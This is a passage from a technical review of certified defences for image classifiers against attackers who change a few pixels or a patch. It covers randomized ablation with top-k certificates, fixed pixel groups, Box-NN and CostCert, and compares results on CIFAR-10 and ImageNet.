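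On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, the betting version needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether an image was certifiable at an l2 radius of 0.5, and 2,130 at a radius of 2. An earlier adaptive method needed 1,976 and 4,623. Confidence sequences would suit BinoCP for lists of any length, because it needs only one vote share. For example, to certify a top-3 label on ImageNet against five changed pixels, one would sample until it is clear whether the label's vote share exceeds 34.6%. For SimuEM, one could run a separate sequence for each label at confidence 1 − α/c.

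Voráček also improves the Clopper-Pearson bound itself. With n votes there are only n + 1 possible counts, and so only n + 1 possible bounds, which makes the bound more conservative than necessary for most shares. Adding a random number to the calculation removes the excess and gives the best possible bound. For ablation with 100,000 copies the gain is small, since in a typical unanimous case the bound would rise only from 0.99993 to 0.99994.

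### Dividing the failure probability among fewer labels

For images with many possible labels, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* reduces the number of simultaneous bounds. It uses a pilot sample of 100 copies to find the strongest labels and merges the weak ones into one group. An upper bound on the group's total share also bounds the share of each label in it. On ImageNet this usually leaves three to five bounds instead of 1,000. With five, the safety margin is about a quarter narrower than under SimuEM. In the paper's Gaussian experiments, the method came close to the better of the two older approaches at both small and large radii. For top-k predictions, one could keep at least the k strongest rivals separate and merge the rest.

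The paper also warns against bounding only the two leading labels at α/2 each, and gives a counterexample. The warning is justified if the leader is chosen as the label with the highest lower bound in the same sample, because when many labels are equally strong, one of them will often get a lower bound that is too high.

If the certified label is fixed before the count, however, a similar shortcut is valid, and it extends to lists. The certificate is correct as long as the bounds hold for that label and for the k rivals with the largest true shares. These k + 1 labels depend on the image and the base classifier, not on the sample, so it is enough to calculate every bound at confidence 1 − α/(k + 1). The rivals do not have to be identified, because when their bounds hold, the k largest upper bounds, taken in order, are at least as large as their true shares. For top-3 predictions on ImageNet,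 this would divide α by 4 instead of 1,000 and make the margin about a quarter narrower, without a pilot sample. Jia and colleagues do not use this shortcut.

### Replacing most of the votes

Lin and colleagues run the base classifier only once. They approximate its response to small input changes with a linear function and derive an approximate distribution of its outputs under noise. Sampling from this distribution takes much less computation than running the network again, and certification was up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. However, the Clopper-Pearson bound applies to the approximate distribution, so the guarantee also depends on how well that distribution matches the network's real votes. The method is designed for l2 changes and would probably not suit ablation, since hiding 95% of an image is not a small change.

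Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, explicitly weaken the guarantee. They replace the certificate with a test that needs little compute, and they use unlabelled images to set how strict it is. The test limits how often, on average over future images, it accepts a prediction that an attack has changed, but it gives no guarantee for any particular image.

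In the ImageNet experiment with Gaussian noise, this limit was 5%. Ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of the images, using 2,000 network runs per image. With the shorter test, 56.1% passed using 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Applying the full certificate to the images that failed the test raised the total to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

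## Certified top-k accuracy on CIFAR10 and ImageNet

Jia and colleagues tested their certificate on 500 CIFAR-10 images and 500 ImageNet images. They used Levine and Feizi's published code to train the base classifiers, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, on ablated images. Each ablated image kept 50 of 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 of 50,176 on ImageNet. They drew 100,000 ablated copies of each test image and set the failure probability α to 0.001.

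If an attacker may change up to five pixels, the true label provably stays in the top three for 78.0% of the CIFAR-10 images and 69.2% of the ImageNet images. It provably stays in first place for 63.6% and 60.8%, respectively. The tables give the full results, as percentages of the test images, alongside those of two methods that add noise.

**CIFAR-10**

| Labels returned | Method | 1 pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
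|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian noise | 11.8 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | Random replacement | 18.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 1 | Ablation, BinoCP | 70.4 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 61.0 |
| 1 | Ablation, SimuEM | 74.6 | 71.8 | 69.0 | 66.0 | 63.6 |
| 3 | Gaussian noise | 24.4 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Ablation, SimuEM | 88.6 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 81.4 | 78.0 |

**ImageNet**

| Labels returned | Method | 1 pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
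|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian noise | 22.6 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 | Random replacement | 33.8 | 19.6 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| 1 | Ablation, BinoCP | 60.2 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| 1 | Ablation, SimuEM | 63.4 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 60.8 |
| 3 | Gaussian noise | 32.6 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | Ablation, SimuEM | 74.0 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 69.8 | 69.2 |

The Gaussian rows use Cohen and colleagues' certificate for one label and the certificate from Jia and colleagues' earlier paper for three. Random replacement is Lee and colleagues' method. Jia and colleagues tried five noise levels for both Gaussian noise and random replacement, and reported the best result at each number of pixels. They used one fixed setting for ablation, so the comparison slightly favours the other two methods.

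### From l2 distances to pixels

The Gaussian certificates guarantee a label within an l2 distance, which has to be converted into a number of pixels. With colour values between 0 and 1, turning one pixel from black to white is an l2 change of √3. Changing r pixels is an l2 change of at most √(3r), so a certified radius of that size covers any change to r pixels. The required radii for one to five pixels are 1.73, 2.45, 3.00, 3.46 and 3.87. The random replacement guarantee is measured in channels, so it has to cover 3r channels.

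For a single label, the Gaussian result at five pixels is zero regardless of the network. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's vote share is 0.99993, and the formula of Cohen and colleagues then gives a radius of 3.81σ. The largest noise level that Jia and colleagues tried was σ = 1, so the radius could not exceed 3.81, and five pixels require 3.87. With σ = 0.5 the limit is 1.91, which is enough for one pixel but not two, and with σ = 0.25 it is too small for even one.

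When the classifier returns three labels, the Gaussian theorem of Jia and colleagues can certify radii up to about 4.4 on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on ImageNet, again with σ = 1. These radii are large enough to cover five pixels, but the label must get at least 99.9% of the votes. Only two of the 500 CIFAR-10 images and 45 of the 500 ImageNet images reach this threshold, which explains the 0.4% and 9.0% in the tables. Under ablation, 47.2% of the votes is enough on CIFAR-10 and 34.6% on ImageNet.

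Noise with σ = 1 also makes images hard to recognise, since its standard deviation equals the whole range from black to white. *DiffSmooth* (2023) reports that a ResNet-50 with this much noise has a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 43.6% at distance zero and 10.4% at distance 3.0, which corresponds to three pixels. The 10.4% is close to the 12.0% in the table above, so the poor Gaussian results are not due to an unusually weak network. A larger σ would raise the limit of 3.81 but reduce accuracy further.

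An l2 guarantee of this size covers far more than changes to a few pixels. A radius of 3.87 would also protect a CIFAR-10 image against an attacker who shifts every channel of every pixel by about 18 of the 255 brightness levels. On ImageNet, it would cover a shift of about 2.5 levels everywhere. A defender who worries only about five pixels doesn't need this extra protection, but the noise still has to be strong enough to provide it.

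The conversion is a little pessimistic, because only pure black, pure white and fully saturated colours can change by 1 in all three channels. If every pixel were middle grey, changing five pixels could change the image by at most 1.94. One could calculate the largest possible change for each image, but it would still be 3.87 for any photograph with at least five pure black or white pixels.

Gaussian smoothing has improved since these experiments. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the best l2 results come from using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary pretrained classifier labels it. This method would probably raise the low Gaussian figures in the tables, but it could not change the zeros at five pixels for a single label, because the noise level and the number of copies determine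 those zeros.

### Ablation, better estimates and longer lists

Most of the improvement comes from ablation itself. On ImageNet with a single label, replacing random noise with blank pixels raises certified accuracy from 33.8% to 60.2% when the attacker changes one pixel, and from 7.0% to 58.6% when the attacker changes five. The gap widens because accuracy drops sharply with noise but barely falls with ablation.

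Estimating the vote shares with SimuEM instead of BinoCP adds much less. On CIFAR-10, the gain is 4.2 percentage points at one pixel (from 70.4% to 74.6%) and 2.6 points at five. On ImageNet, the gains are 3.2 and 2.2 points. As in the Gaussian experiments, SimuEM helps most at small radii.

On CIFAR-10, returning three labels instead of one raises certified accuracy by 14.0 points at one changed pixel and 14.4 at five. On ImageNet, the gain falls from 10.6 to 8.4 points over the same range. Most of the gain in this range probably comes from images whose true label ranks second or third without any attack, because it is already present at one pixel. If it came mainly from longer lists making predictions harder to attack, it should grow with the number of changed pixels. Labels ranked second or third tend to have fewer votes, which may be why the gain shrinks on ImageNet.

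The experiments do not show how much the attacker's shared budget contributes to the top-3 results. The paper does not report the top-3 accuracy from bounding each rival label separately, which would be needed to measure this effect. For three labels, it compares ablation only with Gaussian noise, which ablation would have beaten easily even with a weaker certificate.

### Chance and sampling error

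A classifier that always returns the same three labels has a top-3 accuracy of 30% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally frequent classes, but only 0.3% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Its output never changes, so its certified accuracy is the same for any number of changed pixels. Gaussian smoothing has a lower certified top-3 accuracy on CIFAR-10, 24.4%, even for one changed pixel. When only one label is returned, Gaussian smoothing has a certified accuracy of 11.8% at one pixel, barely above the chance level of 10%.

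The chance level also affects the comparison between datasets. Three different random guesses include the correct label 30% of the time with CIFAR-10's ten classes, but only 0.3% of the time with ImageNet's thousand. At five pixels, ablation has a top-3 accuracy of 78.0% on CIFAR-10 and 69.2% on ImageNet. Rescaled so that chance is 0% and perfect accuracy is 100%, these become 68.6% and 69.1%, and CIFAR-10 no longer leads.

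However, five pixels are 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.01% of an ImageNet image. About 0.5% of an ImageNet image is 245 pixels, far more than the method can certify at these settings.

The accuracies were measured on 500 test images, so they depend partly on which images were selected. The 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which gives a range of 65% to 73% for the ImageNet result and 74% to 82% for CIFAR-10. This margin does not include the small probability that some of the 500 certificates are wrong. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the individual figures because every method was tested on the same number of images from the same test sets, and most differences between ablation and noise are at least ten times the margin of error.

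*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* later used Levine and Feizi's code to retrain ablation classifiers and certify them on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The classifier that kept 50 pixels labelled 72.8% of the images correctly without an attack. Jia and colleagues' 74.6% is higher, even though it allows for one changed pixel. The difference is within the margin of error and may also be partly due to a different network, but the figures for 500 images could be slightly too favourable.

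### Beyond five pixels

The tables stop at five pixels, far below the limit that a unanimous vote sets, Δ(r) < k/(k + 1). Since a copy misses all r changed pixels with probability of roughly (1 − e/d)^r, this condition becomes

(1 − e/d)^r > 1/(k + 1).

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that e/d is small, gives

r < (d/e) · ln(k + 1), approximately.

Keeping half as many pixels therefore doubles the largest possible radius, while each additional label raises it by less than the one before. The exact limits for the default settings are slightly lower than the approximation:

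| Labels returned | CIFAR-10, 50 pixels kept | ImageNet, 1,000 pixels kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 34 |
| 2 | 21 | 54 |
| 3 | 27 | 68 |
| 5 | 35 | 88 |

Many ImageNet images have certified radii close to these limits. Among the images that Levine and Feizi certified for the correct label, the median radius was 33 pixels, one below the maximum for a single label. A radius of 33 requires 98.5% of the votes. The same votes certify a top-3 radius of at least 66 pixels under the rule that uses only the label's own share. So about 30% of all ImageNet test images, half of the 61% that the classifier got right, should have a top-3 radius of 66 or more.

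The same reasoning gives a lower bound for the typical image. Levine and Feizi's median certificate over all ImageNet test images, including misclassified ones, was 16 pixels for one label. Certifying 16 pixels requires 77.5% of the votes, which is enough to certify 37 pixels when the classifier returns three labels. On CIFAR-10 with 50 pixels kept, their median of 7 pixels for one label implies at least 15 for three. A top-1 certificate at this setting can cover at most 13 pixels, so certified accuracy at 15 pixels is zero for one label and at least 50% for three. Returning three labels makes the prediction harder to attack at these larger pixel counts, though the results for one to five pixels hardly show it.

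The ImageNet medians are less precise than they look. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* points out that a median covers only a small part of the certified accuracy curve. On ImageNet the curve is so flat that a small change in accuracy moves the point where it crosses 50% by many pixels. With ablation and BinoCP, Jia and colleagues' top-1 accuracy falls by 1.6 points between one and five changed pixels. Levine and Feizi used 400 images, which gives a margin of error of nearly 5 points around 50%.

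Their results for other settings show how misleading the median over all images can be. It was 0 with 500 pixels kept and 11 with 2,000. Yet with 500 pixels kept, half of the certified images had radii of 63 pixels or more. The median was 0 because the classifier labelled barely more than half of all images correctly, so the median fell on one of its least secure correct predictions.

### Keeping fewer pixels

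With more kept pixels, certified accuracy starts higher but falls to zero sooner. Jia and colleagues found this trade-off for top-3 predictions, as Levine and Feizi had for a single label. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* gives the most detailed figures, which are for a single label and use 100,000 copies per image and α = 0.0001. The accuracies below are in percent and use the certificate of Jia and colleagues.

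| Pixels kept (of 1,024) | No attack | 13 changed | 26 changed | 39 changed | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 78.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 | 72.8 | 27.0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 25 | 68.1 | 43.1 | 12.3 | 0 | 9 |
| 15 | 64.7 | 46.2 | 28.2 | 11.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 61.7 | 47.5 | 34.4 | 22.4 | 10 |
| 5 | 51.8 | 43.1 | 34.7 | 27.1 | 3 |

When the network sees only ten randomly chosen pixels in each copy of a CIFAR10 image, about 1% of the image, a vote over many copies still gives the right answer for 61.7% of images. Keeping ten pixels also gives the highest certified accuracy in the table against an attacker who can change 13 pixels, at 47.5% compared with 27.0% for the default of 50 kept pixels. However, it lowers ordinary accuracy by 11 points. If the attacker can change 39 pixels, keeping only five certifies more images.

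There is little point in extending ablation to larger attacks. With one pixel kept, accuracy without an attack is 19.6%, about twice the chance level. At 117 changed pixels, the best ablation setting the paper tested certifies 8.5% of the images, less than the 10% accuracy of a classifier that always gives the same label.

Levine and Feizi found a maximum median of 7 pixels, whereas the table reaches 10. Most of this difference comes from the certificate. With ten pixels kept, the votes are so scattered that the true label often leads with less than half of them. The majority certificate then fails on many images even for one changed pixel, and its median radius at this setting is 0, compared with 10 for the certificate with separate bounds for the rivals. The improvement must come from estimating the rivals' vote shares separately, because the single-label formula by Jia and colleagues differs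 from the older gap certificate only by a rounding step with no practical effect. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* instead credits the improvement to the tight analysis by Jia and colleagues.

This suggests that the default of 50 kept pixels is also too high for top-3 predictions against larger attacks. A label needs a smaller share of the votes to make a list of three than to be the single prediction, so scattered votes do less harm. Keeping 25 pixels instead of 50 raises the limit for three labels from 27 pixels to 54. This helps less against attacks of up to five pixels, since the default limit is already more than five times as high.

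### More copies and higher confidence

The other two settings matter less. Jia and colleagues found that drawing more copies raised the certified accuracy, while changing α made a negligible difference as long as α was small. The safety margins explain both results. For a CIFAR-10 label with about half of the votes, SimuEM subtracts 5.9 percentage points from the observed share with 1,000 copies, 1.9 points with 10,000 and 0.6 points with 100,000. With only 1,000 copies, this subtraction alone makes many images fall short of the required share.

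At 100,000 copies, raising the allowed error rate α from 0.001 to 0.01 would narrow the margin from 0.59 to 0.49 points, and lowering it to 0.0001 would widen the margin to 0.67. Few images have a vote share that falls in such a narrow band, so a user can have much higher confidence with almost no loss of certified accuracy.

### Results since 2022

No later paper appears to have repeated the top-k experiments for scattered pixels with a stronger base classifier, so 78.0% and 69.2% remain the reference figures for five changed pixels. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) continues the work on top-k predictions, but for attackers who control a connected patch of the image. For scattered pixels and a single label, a method that divides the pixels into fixed groups has raised the best median radius on CIFAR-10 to 13 pixels, from the 10 achieved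 by ablation.

Other recent work, such as *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025), tries to prove the robustness of ordinary networks without voting. That paper notes that its results also apply to other data, such as texts in which an attacker replaces a few words. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) present the newest method in *FocusBranch*.

The method first replaces the network with linear functions that are guaranteed to lie below its margin, the amount by which the right label's score exceeds a rival's. The worst attack on a linear function is easy to find by adding up the largest reductions that individual pixels could cause, one for each pixel the attacker may change. If the margin stays positive after these reductions, the proof is complete.

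If the proof fails, the method splits the attacks into smaller groups, for example by requiring that at least two of the changed pixels lie in a certain region. The linear bounds are tighter for a smaller group, so the proof may then succeed. If the bounds still fail for a group with only one set of pixels, an exact solver checks whether an attack on those pixels exists.

Deng and colleagues tested their method on images that the network labelled correctly and for which no successful attack was known. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing pictures, they proved robustness against five changed pixels for 641 of 740 combinations of image and network. CIFAR-10 was much harder. They tried ten images on one network with 4,852 neurons, and five qualified for a proof against three changed pixels. The method succeeded on four of those, in about five minutes each on average. They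 reported no results for ImageNet or for lists of top-k labels.

These proofs hold with certainty, instead of with 99.9% confidence as in ablation, and the user can run the network once per image instead of thousands of times. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that ablation gives strong certificates, but point out that each prediction needs a lot of computation. Ablation still certifies many more pixels for a large network and colour photographs.

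Recent attacks on classifiers often allow more changed pixels than the 2022 tables cover. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* allows up to 20 on CIFAR-10 and 20, 50 or 100 on ImageNet. At the default settings, ablation cannot certify a top-1 prediction against 20 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 or 50 on ImageNet, but it can certify that a label is in the top three in both cases. For 100 changed pixels on ImageNet, even top-3 certification requires keeping fewer than about 700 pixels per ablated copy.

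A better base classifier would help most on ImageNet, where accuracy is lost mainly on photographs that the network fails to recognise at all. On CIFAR-10, a better network would also have to classify the randomized copies of each image more consistently.

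## Guarantees from fixed groups of pixels and for contiguous patches

Randomized ablation needs thousands of network runs per image because it chooses the visible pixels at random. Feature partition aggregation instead divides the pixels into fixed groups and trains a separate network on each. Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd introduced it in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*. With 25 groups on CIFAR-10, each network receives the same 40 or 41 of the 1,024 pixels from every image and has one vote.

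Every pixel belongs to exactly one group, so changing it can alter at most one vote. The method counts all the votes rather than a sample, so the guarantee holds with certainty. Labelling and certifying an image takes only 25 network runs.

Hammoudeh and Lowd got their best results on images by going through the pixels row by row and assigning them to the groups in turn, so that each network receives a thin grid of pixels from all over the picture. With 25 groups, this certified 53.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images against eight changed pixels, compared with 42.5% for random groups. A random group may contain several neighbouring pixels, which mostly repeat one another, and miss other parts of the picture. Assigning pixels in turn fails to spread them out, however, if the number of groups equals the width of the image. With 32 groups, each network would get a single column of a CIFAR-10 picture.

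### One pixel, one vote

Suppose 100 groups vote on the dog image, with 40 votes for "dog", 30 for "cat", 15 for "horse", 10 for "deer" and 5 for "frog". As shown earlier, the greedy algorithm, which moves one vote at a time from "dog" to the strongest label outside the list, needs 19 votes to push "dog" out of the top three. The attacker must change one pixel to move each vote, so the certified radius is 18 pixels.

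This radius is exactly tight for lists of any length, without the extra pixel in the theorem of Jia and colleagues. Under ablation, one more changed pixel gives the attacker a batch of copies, which may not divide evenly among the rivals. With fixed groups, it gives exactly one vote, so the attacker can carry out each step of the algorithm by changing a pixel in a group that votes "dog". Each step narrows the gap between "dog" and the next label by two votes, the most that changing one pixel can do.

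A label with no votes can still be in the list if the tie-breaking rule favours it. In this special case, the algorithm takes votes from the leading label.

Hammoudeh and Lowd give no compact formula for lists, but the condition for ablation supplies one if ties count against the label. Let v be the label's votes and Vₜ the total votes of the t weakest among its k strongest rivals. The label survives r changed pixels if, for at least one t from 1 to k,

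r < (t·v − Vₜ) / (t + 1).

For the dog image, t = 2 gives (80 − 25)/3, or 18.3, and therefore 18 pixels again.

With the same vote shares, ablation would do slightly better than fixed groups. If each copy keeps ten pixels, one changed pixel affects about 1% of the votes, as with 100 groups, but ablation would certify 20 pixels for "dog", or 19 after estimating the shares from 100,000 copies. This is because some ablated copies contain two or more changed pixels and still count as only one vote each, whereas with fixed groups an attacker can choose pixels that are all in different groups.

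The difference grows with the size of the attack. If all votes agree, 100 fixed groups can certify at most 49 pixels for a single label and 74 for a list of three. Ablation that keeps ten pixels can certify up to 68 and 131, respectively. If fixed groups do better in practice, it must be because the networks' votes are more accurate or the method makes better use of them.

### A median of 13 pixels instead of 10

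Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the methods on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, for single labels:

| Method | Setting | Images labelled correctly | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 75 pixels kept | 78.5% | 7 |
| Ablation, Jia and colleagues | 15 pixels kept | 64.7% | 10 |
| Fixed groups, most votes win | 115 groups | 62.4% | 11 |
| Fixed groups, run-off | 40 groups | 75.0% | 10 |
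| Fixed groups, run-off | 115 groups | 62.4% | 13 |

Fixed groups with a run-off are 10 percentage points more accurate than ablation at the same median radius of 10 pixels. At almost the same accuracy as ablation, their median radius is 13 pixels.

Rezaei and colleagues had developed the run-off, a second round of voting, for defences against manipulated training data. In ordinary voting, a network that votes "frog" has no influence on the contest between "dog" and "cat". In the run-off, every network votes again, choosing whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher. To change the result, the attacker has to push the winner out of the top two in the first round or get a label into the second round that beats it. Keeping the winner in the top two is a top-2 problem, so a certificate for lists also helps to protect a single label.

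Without the run-off, the lead over ablation is only one pixel, and some of that may come from differences in training. For their groups, Hammoudeh and Lowd used a small ResNet9 that labels 95.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when given all the pixels. They trained the ablation classifiers with Levine and Feizi's older code, and the unprotected network in Levine and Feizi's experiments reached 93.0%. A run-off between ablated copies would probably help ablation too.

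The rise from 7 to 10 pixels between the two ablation rows comes from better estimates of the vote shares and from keeping fewer pixels. The theorem of Jia and colleagues does not contribute, because for a single label it changes only the rounding. The two effects can be separated using the supplement to *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, which lists the medians of both versions for each number of kept pixels. With 75 pixels kept, both medians are 7. With 50, the older version has 7 and the newer 8, and with 30 or 35 they have 7 and 9. So at settings where the older version does best, estimating the rivals' shares with SimuEM adds up to two pixels. The third pixel comes from keeping only 15 pixels, where the older version falls to 3 while the newer one reaches 10. MNIST shows the same pattern. Both versions have a median of 8 with 45 pixels kept, but with 25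 kept the older has 6 and the newer 10.

Fixed groups no longer outperform ablation against larger attacks. With 115 groups and no run-off, certified accuracy is 29.1% at 30 changed pixels and 18.9% at 40. Ablation that keeps ten pixels labels about as many images correctly before an attack and certifies 22.4% at 39 changed pixels. This is consistent with the lower ceiling for fixed groups, although a run-off or more groups would improve their results.

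The difference in speed is much larger. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 7.3 milliseconds with 115 groups and 5.4 seconds with ablation, 743 times as long. Most of the difference arises because ablation needs 100,000 network runs instead of 115. Training is slower with groups because each group needs its own network. On one computer, training took about twice as long with 25 groups as it did for ablation, and ten times as long with 115, but the networks are independent, so several computers can share the work.

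Hammoudeh and Lowd report no results for ImageNet, and note that the amount of training required has kept similar defences from being applied to it. Their experiments also cover only single labels, so they give no measured accuracy for lists to compare with the 78.0% and 69.2% of Jia and colleagues. The run-off returns only one label, so lists would have to rely on ordinary voting.

### Altered training data

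Ablation protects against changes made to an image after training. Fixed groups also protect against altered training images, because each network receives only the pixels in its group, even during training. If an attacker changes the top left pixel in all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and in the test image, only one network can be affected, so the attack counts as one pixel. With 180 groups, 41.0% of the test images have a radius of at least 25. For these images, the prediction holds even if the attacker changes the same 25 positions in every training image, a total of 1.25 million pixels.

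The basic guarantee requires correct training labels. All the networks learn from the same labels, so in the worst case one wrong label could affect every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe variants that divide the training images or their labels among the networks, which limits the effect of a wrong label but leaves each network with less to learn from.

The fixed-group method is meant for data from many sources, such as a network of sensors in which an attacker controls one sensor and can falsify its reading in every record. Fixed groups also suit this kind of data because they work with decision trees, which handle ablated inputs poorly. In a test of predicting temperature to within 3°C from 128 features, such as date and location, fixed groups gave a median certified radius of four features, compared with one for ablation with a linear model.

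### Boxes around the data

Box-NN reaches a slightly higher median on MNIST without any voting. Pal, Vidal and Sulam developed it in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*. Box-NN describes each class by a set of boxes, each giving an allowed range of brightness for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their range, which is the smallest number of pixels that must change to bring the image into the box. The classifier returns the label of the nearest box.

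Suppose an image of a handwritten 3 is 10 pixels away from the nearest box for "3" and 37 away from the nearest box for any other digit. Changing one pixel can raise the first distance by at most 1 and lower the second by at most 1, so it narrows the gap of 27 by at most 2. After 13 changes, the box for "3" is still nearer by at least one pixel. In general, the label cannot change if the number of changed pixels is below half the gap.

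Pal, Vidal and Sulam state this certificate for one label. One could extend it to a list of k labels by measuring the gap to the kth nearest other label. With votes, comparing the labels one by one overestimates the attacker, who has to divide a budget among the rival labels. The comparison would not overestimate the attacker in this way here, because a single new pixel value can bring the image closer to the boxes of several digits at once.

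Good boxes are hard to find because a pixel is either inside its range or outside it. A small shift of the range therefore usually changes nothing and gives a training algorithm no direction for adjusting it. To solve this, Pal, Vidal and Sulam measure how far outside its range each pixel lies during training. They start with narrow boxes around randomly chosen training images and then adjust them.

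| Method | Median radius on MNIST | Median radius on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Box-NN | 13 | 22 |
| Fixed groups, run-off | 12 | – |
| Ablation, Jia and colleagues | 10 | – |
| Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 8 | 16 |

Box-NN gets these radii by sacrificing accuracy when the attacker changes few pixels or none. Pal, Vidal and Sulam report no results for CIFAR-10 and say that learning the boxes becomes harder on more complicated data. Most MNIST digits sit in the middle of a plain background, so a range for each pixel helps a lot in identifying the digit. A dog in a colour photograph can appear anywhere and in many shades, so a box that covers many such photographs would exclude very little.

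A theorem about where images lie motivates Box-NN. If a classifier withstands ε changed pixels in images of n pixels, most images of at least one class must lie in a region of volume at most C·exp(−ε²/n), where the space of all images has volume 1. The constant C depends on the classifier and is at least 1. For 13 changed pixels in an MNIST image of 784, the exponential factor is 0.81, so the theorem places almost no restriction on the data at the radii that Box-NN certifies. It becomes informative only well above 28 pixels, the square root of 784. The measured radii are better evidence that the approach suits simple images.

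### Patches as a restricted attack

A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels, but they are all in one contiguous region. A certificate for changes to any r pixels also covers a patch of any shape with up to r pixels, or several patches with at most r pixels in total. A certificate only for patches can be much stronger because the attacker has far fewer options. A 5 × 5 square can be placed in 784 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, while there are about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose any 25 pixels.

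Levine and Feizi adapted ablation to contiguous patches in 2020. Each copy shows one connected part of the image, such as a vertical stripe. There are few enough stripes to use them all, so the certificate holds with certainty. A compact patch touches only some of the stripes.

Chiang and colleagues had already used interval bounds, rather than votes, to certify images against patches. For a given position of the patch, the pixels inside it can have any value from 0 to 1, and the others keep their known values. The method calculates the range of possible outputs for each neuron, using each layer's ranges to calculate the next layer's, up to the scores for the labels. If the lowest possible score of the right label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no patch in that position can change the answer.

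The ranges soon become too wide because the method treats neurons as independent even when they respond to the same pixel. If two neurons both output the brightness of one pixel, the difference between them is always zero, but their ranges show only that it lies between −1 and 1. Such errors add up from layer to layer. According to Zhou and colleagues in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, the method can certify only low-resolution images.

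Hammoudeh and Lowd compare certificates for a 5 × 5 square with certificates for all eight rectangles that contain 24 pixels, from 1 × 24 to 24 × 1. The figures are percentages of the CIFAR-10 test images:

| Method | Least favourable 24-pixel rectangle | Most favourable 24-pixel rectangle | 5 × 5 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | – | – | 30.3 |
| Ablation, Jia and colleagues | 37.3 | 37.3 | 36.4 |
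| Fixed groups, run-off | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.0 |
| Levine and Feizi's method for patches | 0.0 | 72.7 | 57.7 |
| BagCert | 43.1 | 60.2 | 60.0 |

Ablation certifies more images than interval bounds do, even though its guarantee covers any 25 pixels and theirs covers only a square. Levine and Feizi's method for patches is far better than ablation against squares but can fail completely against other shapes. For example, if the copies are vertical stripes, a patch one pixel high and 24 pixels wide overlaps at least 24 of the 32 columns, so it can affect most of the votes. BagCert, a voting method by Metzen and Yatsura, depends less on the shape. Against the 24-pixel rectangle it handles worst, it is only 1.5 percentage points ahead of fixed groups, whose guarantee also holds when the 24 pixels are scattered.

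### Top-k certificates for patches

Patches can also change the order of ranked results. Zhou and colleagues show examples from an earlier attack on the image search of two Chinese shopping sites, Taobao and JD. One patch moved the correct product to second place, and another pushed it out of the top two results.

Two earlier voting methods, PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet, had certificates for such lists, but they compared the labels one by one. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with 17 copies of a panda picture, of which nine vote "panda", four "dog" and four "cat". If a patch covers three of the copies that vote "panda", that label keeps six certain votes and its two rivals have four each. A label-by-label comparison adds the three covered copies to "dog", for a total of seven votes, and adds the same three copies to "cat", also for a total of seven. It therefore guarantees only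 that "panda" is in the top three, which is always true with three labels.

Their method, CostCert, calculates how many votes the attacker would need. The attacker needs two votes for "dog" and two for "cat" to bring both level with "panda", four in all, but the patch controls only three. "Panda" is therefore certain to stay in the top two. In general, CostCert takes the strongest rivals, as many as it takes to push the true label out of the list, and adds up the votes they need to draw level with it. The label is safe if this total is larger than the number of copies the patch can touch, wherever the patch is placed.

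CostCert uses the shared-budget argument again, but also takes the patch's position into account. An attacker who can change scattered pixels can target copies that vote for the true label. A patch affects all the copies it touches, and some of them may have voted for a rival, which then loses those votes. For each position, CostCert counts only the votes from copies the patch does not touch.

For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues used images of 224 × 224 pixels and made 224 copies of each, with each copy showing a vertical stripe 19 pixels wide. A patch m pixels wide touches m + 18 stripes. The next table gives the percentage of images certified against a square patch 39 pixels wide, which covers 3% of the image. The first two columns of results use the same network and votes, so they differ only in the certificate.

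| Labels returned | Label by label | CostCert | PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 42.8 | 49.5 | 48.7 |
| 3 | 45.1 | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| 5 | 47.2 | 64.0 | 58.3 |

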